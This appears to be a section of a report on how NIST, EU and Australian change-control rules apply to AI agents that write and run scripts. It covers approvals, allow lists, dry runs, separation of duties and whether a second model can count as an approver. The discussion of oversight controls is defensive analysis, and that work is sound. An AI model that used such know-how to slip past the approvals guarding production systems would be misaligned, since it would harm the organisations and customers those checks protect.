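NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) contains the change-control entry that most US federal systems have to follow. NIST updated the catalogue in August 2025 but listed no changes to that entry. The entry lets an organisation decide which types of change to control, so a company could define the deactivation class as one of those types.

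Two additions are stricter. According to CSF Tools, changes to systems that need moderate or high protection must be tested, validated and documented before they are finalised. A dry run in a database transaction fits this requirement well. Systems that need high protection must also block changes automatically until the designated approvals arrive. The text doesn't specify whether one approval can cover a class of later changes. Reading it that way seems reasonable if the harness enforces the limits, but an auditor might disagree.

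Allow lists are harder to reconcile with runtime code. NIST describes them as permitting only authorised software to run, and suggests checking programs by hash or digital signature, possibly down to individual scripts. The list cannot already contain the hash of a script that the agent has just written. If the company lists only the Python interpreter, it has in effect authorised every Python script. A narrow tool interface better serves the control's purpose, because the company can list the functions that have any effect.

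NIST plans versions of these controls for single agents and for groups of agents. Its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* still lists both as proposed use cases. NIST renamed the project in October 2026 after an executive order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The project's published drafts so far are a concept paper and an outline for predictive AI.

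### What the EU requires of financial firms

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act shares its initials with the research programme DORA but has nothing to do with it. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024) sets out the details for banks, insurers and other financial firms. Its article on change management covers "all changes to software, hardware, firmware components, systems, or security parameters". For each change, the firm's procedures have to include:

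- a check that the change meets security requirements
- a record of its purpose, scope, timeline and expected outcome
- controlled testing
- a way to abort the change or recover from it
- approval that is independent of whoever requests and carries out the change

A firm can make an emergency change first, but it must then document, assess and approve it.

A new model version, tool or permission setting for an agent would normally fall under this article. The account cleanup is less clear, because the list doesn't mention data and deactivating 1,200 customers may be an ordinary operation rather than a change to a system. The firm would have to log it either way, since the logging rules cover both operations and changes. Those rules also require protection against tampering, a way to detect logging failures, and synchronised clocks.

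The article on software development could be a bigger obstacle. It requires firms to test and approve systems before use, and to review source code with static and dynamic testing. The same requirements apply, on a risk-based approach, to systems that people outside the IT department develop. The text doesn't specify whether a script that runs once is a "system". If it is, an agent's script needs a code review, which the firm can hardly complete in a few seconds unless it can justify lighter checks because the risk is low.

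The European Commission also restricts where a firm can do dry runs. Test environments may normally hold production data only in anonymised, pseudonymised or randomised form, though real data is allowed for specific tests, for a limited time and with approval. A firm that tried every script on a full copy of its customer table would probably break this rule. It could avoid the copy by running the script on the production database and rolling it back, but according to the regulation's preamble, testing in production should happen only in exceptional circumstances. A firm could argue that such a dry run is part of making the change, though nothing in the text confirms this.

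### Official guidance on agents

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners go further in some ways, although their guidance is advice, not law. They recommend using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and requiring a person's approval where an error would have serious consequences, such as deleting critical records. Deleting 1,200 customer accounts would surely count, while deactivating them under tested limits might not, although customer accounts are sensitive data. In July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate again recommended human approval for high-impact or sensitive actions. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency also tells government agencies to ensure that people can intervene in irreversible or high-risk actions.

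### Who counts as a separate approver

The texts describe separation of duties differently:

| Text | What it asks for |
| --- | --- |
| NIST, separation of duties | The organisation decides which duties to divide among different individuals or roles |
| NIST, dual authorisation | Two qualified individuals approve and carry out selected changes |
| EU regulation | The function that approves a change is independent of those that request it and carry it out |
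| Guidance from the six agencies | Several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and a person also approves those with high stakes |

With an ordinary approval prompt, the employee who asks for the cleanup also approves the script that the agent writes and runs. Although someone other than the agent has approved the code, as in code review, the same person has requested and approved the change, which the EU rule is meant to prevent. With the pre-approved class, the employee requests the cleanup, the database team has approved the limits, and the agent carries it out. This division of roles is much closer to the rule.

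None of the texts settles whether a model approver is enough. The European Commission refers to "functions" and doesn't say that a person must make each decision, so a model approver might qualify if a separate team controls its instructions. It probably wouldn't if the team that runs the agent can loosen them. NIST's dual authorisation is stricter, because both approvers must be individuals with the necessary skills who are accountable for the change, and a second model can't meet that condition.

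### The evidence on approval boards

None of these texts requires a change advisory board to approve every change. NIST calls for a body to oversee change control and gives such boards as an example, and the EU article does not mention them.

In 2019, DORA found that approval by an outside board or senior manager was associated with worse software delivery performance. It found no evidence that more formal outside review was associated with fewer failed changes. DORA's explanation, which its data supported, is that slow approval leads teams to release less often and in larger batches, which are riskier. But poor performance may also be part of the reason the approvals exist, since DORA says organisations often add them after stability problems.

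Later evidence is similar. In Forrester's *The New Change Management*, sending every change to a board did not correlate with better availability or a lower failure rate, but effective change management as a whole correlated strongly with availability. The Financial Conduct Authority found that boards had approved over 90% of the major changes it reviewed, and at some firms had never rejected one, according to HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021). The authority questioned how effective such boards were. But about 96% of major changes caused no incident, so even a careful board would approve most of them. A high approval rate therefore doesn't show whether a board caught the bad changes, and the same is true of permission prompts in Claude Code.

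This research concerns planned releases, and the 2019 findings predate today's agents. The effect on batch size could still apply to agent-written scripts. If every script waited a day for approval, users would have a reason to ask for one large script instead of ten small ones, and a large script is harder to check. DORA keeps a role for boards in coordinating teams and deciding how much risk the business should accept. Approving a class of actions fits that role better than reviewing individual scripts such as `cleanup.py`.

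### Amazon's disputed outages

Amazon says it made peer review mandatory for production access after a December 2025 interruption to one AWS service in one region. GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools* covers the dispute over the cause. Amazon attributes the interruption to a misconfigured role and says the same mistake could have happened with any tool.

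A second report is less certain. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites the Financial Times for an internal Amazon email from March 2026 that said junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. It says that only one of the recent incidents involved such a tool, and that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice the tool took from an outdated internal wiki.

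The peer review is therefore confirmed, but Amazon doesn't present it as a response to AI and hasn't published figures on whether it reduced incidents. If it means that a colleague checks each grant of production access, it could work for agents too, because that check happens before the agent writes any code. In the second case, correcting the wiki would have helped more than a senior engineer's sign-off, unless that engineer knew the page was out of date.
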